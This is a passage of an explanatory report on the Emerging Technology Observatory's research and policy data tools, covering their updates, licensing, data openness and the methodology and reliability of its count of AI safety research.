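| PATHWISE | October 2025 | US technology workforce and education | Active |
| Map of Patents | July 2026 | Clusters of patents | Active |

Most of these dates come from the Emerging Technology Observatory's blog. An older list from the observatory, *Our tools*, also included a glossary of more than 15,000 Chinese technical terms, which is missing from the current list.

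### What each tool added

The Country Activity Tracker and the Research Almanac both use the merged corpus. The tracker compares countries, while the Almanac shows the growth of a topic, such as robotics, and its leading countries, universities and companies. The Almanac covered only AI at first, and ETO later added biology, cybersecurity and chips.

Software normally refreshes the corpus every week, but the years covered by the Almanac advance one at a time. The Emerging Technology Observatory announced in August 2026, in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, that every page had moved from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024. The delay makes sense because databases are slow to add new articles, and the Observatory warns that the latest two years may be materially incomplete.

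The Supply Chain Explorer covers the materials, equipment, processes, countries and firms behind advanced logic chips. Staff compiled its information, which needs manual updates. ETO released a major update in July 2025 and added 2025 data in late summer 2026.

ORCA compiled data on the open-source software that researchers use. In September 2026, Scout's editors published their thirtieth set of picks from Chinese news and commentary. PARAT, which CSET had built before ETO existed, was relaunched in 2024 with data on the publications, patents and workforces of hundreds of companies, from startups to the S&P 500.

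AGORA, short for AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, requires the most human judgment. It collects documents that deal directly with AI. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 does not qualify, even though it may apply to a discriminatory algorithm, but a federal regulation applying the act to such algorithms would. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes how a document gets in:

1. A screener checks that it is in scope and splits it into segments. From a huge law such as the annual defense authorization act, the screener takes only the parts about AI.
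2. A language model drafts summaries.
3. An annotator corrects the summaries and decides which of 77 tags apply. The tags cover risks, harms, governance strategies, incentives for compliance, and sectors.
4. A second annotator reviews the whole document and settles any disagreements with the first.

Summaries go into the dataset before step 3, with a flag that lets users filter out unchecked ones. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* went from version 1.17.0 in May 2025 to version 1.30.0 in June 2026, or about one release a month.

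AGORA's coverage is uneven. ETO aims to add every federal AI law and regulation enacted or proposed since 2020 within a few months, but it has collected state and foreign documents as it came across them. A count of AGORA's documents by country would therefore reflect ETO's collecting more than how much each country regulates AI. CSET's *Expanded collaboration to boost critical AI governance data and tracking tool*, from summer 2026, announced that teams from MIT and Carnegie Mellon University had joined Purdue University, a partner from the beginning, to find, screen and annotate documents. CSET still hosts the tool, which had passed 1,000 documents by then.

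PATHWISE tracks workers and education in AI and cybersecurity across US regions. Its full name begins with "Prototype Analytics", so ETO evidently considered it unfinished. ETO released an update in June 2026.

The newest tool is the Map of Patents, which the Emerging Technology Observatory lists as released on 28 July 2026. According to the Observatory's *Chart the innovation landscape*, the Map covers hundreds of millions of documents from 107 patent authorities, grouped into more than 116,000 clusters. Companies often file for the same invention in several countries, so the Map counts those filings as one patent family. The software links families by citations, by the wording of titles and abstracts, and by the descriptions of the classification codes that examiners assign. It runs the clustering five times and keeps only the links between families that were grouped together in at least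 two runs.

Users can see which clusters are growing and who owns the patents in them. The results call for caution because the Map includes applications that examiners may reject and leaves out inventions that companies keep secret. Its growth rating uses the date of the first patent granted in each family, so a new line of invention can take years to affect the rating.

### Retirements and rebuilds

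ETO retired ORCA and PARAT on 25 March 2026. PARAT had been an ETO tool for 21 months, and ETO had updated its data as recently as October 2025. PARAT was the tool in which donations from technology companies posed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the Almanac still ranks companies, including the donors Microsoft and Nvidia.

The data behind the remaining research tools changed too. In *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, from October 2025, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) said it had removed Web of Science from the merged corpus, which reduced the number of publications by about 7 percent. ETO checked that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields. It also replaced most of its suppliers' data on authors' organizations with the output of its own matching software. This added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, so some national counts fell.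 ETO had paused updates to many of its tools and datasets around the turn of 2025 while it worked on the sources.

The Map of Science followed in December. Its old clusters were based on citations alone, and the Emerging Technology Observatory acknowledged in *Big changes to the Map of Science* that some contained unrelated articles because one had cited another. ETO added text similarity to fix this, but the new clusters do not correspond one-to-one to the more than 85,000 old ones, so an analyst who had been following an old cluster would have to start again with a new one. ETO also removed information about funders from the Map, which is a loss for a tool meant to inform research policy. As recently as February 2025, ETO had published an analysis of federal funding for American research on AI and biology.

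Until April 2026, users had to work out a cluster's subject from an ID number and a list of keywords. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *New update to the Map of Science* gave every cluster a title and a one-sentence summary. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview writes them from the cluster's main fields, its keywords and the titles of ten central articles. The observatory warns that the model may invent things. The observatory runs a second prompt over the summaries and checks some by hand, but it describes the prompt as enforcing neutral wording and length, which would not catch false statements, so the titles are best treated as labels for browsing.

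CSET has also worked on the weak growth forecasts. The Emerging Technology Observatory announced a new classifier for them on its *ETO Blog* in late summer 2026.

### How open is the data?

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Terms of Use* put ETO's material under a Creative Commons license, CC BY-NC 4.0, unless it specifies otherwise. People may copy, share and adapt the material if they credit ETO and do not use it commercially. A consultancy that wants to sell a product built on AGORA, for example, needs permission. The default license does not meet stricter definitions of open data, which require that commercial use be allowed. The terms also forbid automated scraping and note that third parties may own some of the material.

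Downloads have become easier over time. In the Map of Science and the Map of Patents, users can export a filtered list of clusters as a spreadsheet file. ETO opened a dataset portal in fall 2024, and by that December the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Direct access to our data* listed six datasets:

- national metrics on AI research, patents and investment
- metrics on research across borders
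- indicators of companies' AI activity
- the chip supply chain data
- the AGORA documents
- the OpenAlex overlay, which adds CSET's labels to an open index of publications.

In December 2026 the home page of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) listed only three datasets: the national metrics, the cross-border metrics and the overlay. More than that can be downloaded. ETO also distributes AGORA through Zenodo, a public research repository, and in July 2026 it added a dataset of its research and patent clusters there. The dataset includes each cluster's title, summary, top papers or patents, and leading organizations, but not everything that the Map of Science displays. The Map's user guide still describes the cluster data as closed, which is out of date.

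The merged corpus remains closed, but the overlay gets around some of the licensing restrictions that prevent ETO from sharing full records. It contains ETO's own judgments about the records, each attached to an OpenAlex identification number, so users can get the rest of the record from OpenAlex for free.

The Emerging Technology Observatory first released its overlay for OpenAlex in April 2024 and updates it monthly. Each row gives the language of an article's title and abstract, followed by true or false for eight subjects. If OpenAlex includes Chen and Lefèvre's lung paper, its row would probably have "true" for AI and computer vision and "false" for chip design. The subjects are left blank for articles with neither an English title nor an English abstract. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation helped pay for the subject labels.

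One purpose of the 2025 overhaul was to move to more open sources, and ETO said dropping Web of Science would allow more downloads. The cluster dataset appeared nine months later. But the corpus still uses The Lens, which ETO classes as commercial, so outsiders can check many of ETO's labels but cannot rebuild its totals exactly.

### Counting AI safety research

AI safety is one of the eight subjects in the overlay, and ETO's count of safety research has become one of its better-known findings. The field had no journal or standard category of its own, so ETO had to write its own definition, and the count depends heavily on it.

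The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools*, from June 2023, defines safety research as work on making AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. The lung paper would not count, because its only goal is to read scans accurately. A follow-up testing whether the network fails on scans from another hospital's machines probably would. The definition also covers explainability, bias, alignment with human values, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It leaves out most work on privacy, abstract arguments about ethics, and research agendas.

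ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the ETO staff 75 percent of the time. The team then wrote 83 rough rules, mostly keyword searches, to label a larger set of articles, and trained a classifier on that set. Of the articles the classifier flagged, 73.1 percent were safety research (its precision), and it found 79.8 percent of the safety research articles (its recall).

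These errors partly cancel out. If the same rates held across the corpus, the true number of safety articles would be about 92 percent (0.731 / 0.798) of the number flagged. That is doubtful, because the published scores imply that about three in ten articles in the test set concerned safety, a far higher share than in AI research as a whole. Precision usually falls when the target is rarer, although ordinary AI papers may be easier to rule out than the borderline ones in the test.

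ETO published its first results in April 2024 in *The state of global AI safety research* and repeated the analysis a year later in *Still a drop in the bucket*.

| | April 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 |
| Safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 |
| Growth over the period | 315% | 312% |
| Share of all AI research | 2% | About 2% |
| Average citations (all AI articles: 16) | 33 | 28 |
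| Articles with American authors | 40% | 30% |
| Articles with Chinese authors | 12% | 12% |
| Articles with European authors | 19% | 18% |
| Most-cited tenth with American authors | 58% | 44% |

The main finding held up. Safety research roughly quadrupled in each period but was still about 2 percent of AI research, because the whole field was growing. That percentage is rounded, so the share could have changed a fair amount.

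The national shares are less reliable. ETO wrote in 2025 that the American share of top-cited work had slipped "a couple percentage points" relative to Europe's, but by its own figures the American lead had shrunk from 43 points to 27.

The Almanac's current page, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, covers 2019–2024 and puts the American share at 21 percent, or 11,829 articles. The 2025 figures imply about 13,500 American articles for 2018–2023. The total should have risen, because the new period replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. It fell instead, most likely because ETO had revised its affiliation data and dropped Web of Science. The three American shares are therefore not reliable evidence of a trend.

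The count omits articles without an English title or abstract, which affects China most. The corpus covers journals, conferences, preprint servers and similar venues, so it would normally miss research that appears only in a blog post. It also misses unpublished research. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety*, a news report on the 2024 figures, pointed out that the largest technology companies do extensive safety research that they never publish.

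The count may be both too broad and too narrow for readers worried about future AI systems escaping human control. It includes a lot of work on explainability and bias in today's systems. But ETO told its annotators that papers were less likely to qualify if their main contribution was to reframe a problem or pose questions for future research, as early work on unfamiliar risks often does. The number of articles is also a poor measure of effort, since a short workshop paper counts as much as a three-year project.

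### Who uses the tools?

ETO wrote in December 2023 that thousands of people had relied on the Map of Science over the past year. It also says that people in universities, industry and government consult the Map when making decisions about research planning and national security. CSET says in an announcement that policymakers in the United States and the European Union have used AGORA, but it names no agency, legislature or decision there, so the claim is hard to check.

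There is better evidence that the press has used the tools. The *Nature* articles drew on CSET's data, and DailyAI's story shows that the safety count reached a general audience.

Librarians have also taken an interest. Price (2024), in *New Research Tool*, reported AGORA's release to readers of a library trade site, and Texas Tech University Libraries' *AGORA* recommends the archive in a research guide. These are modest signs, since listing a tool takes little effort and does not show how many students use it.

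The most substantial research use comes from people who work with CSET. MIT's AI Risk Initiative has sorted more than 1,000 AGORA documents, according to CSET's *In The News*. CSET analysts used the patent clusters before their public release to study the effects of research funding from the US National Institutes of Health and Canada's three main funding agencies. These projects provide little evidence of demand from people with no connection to the center.
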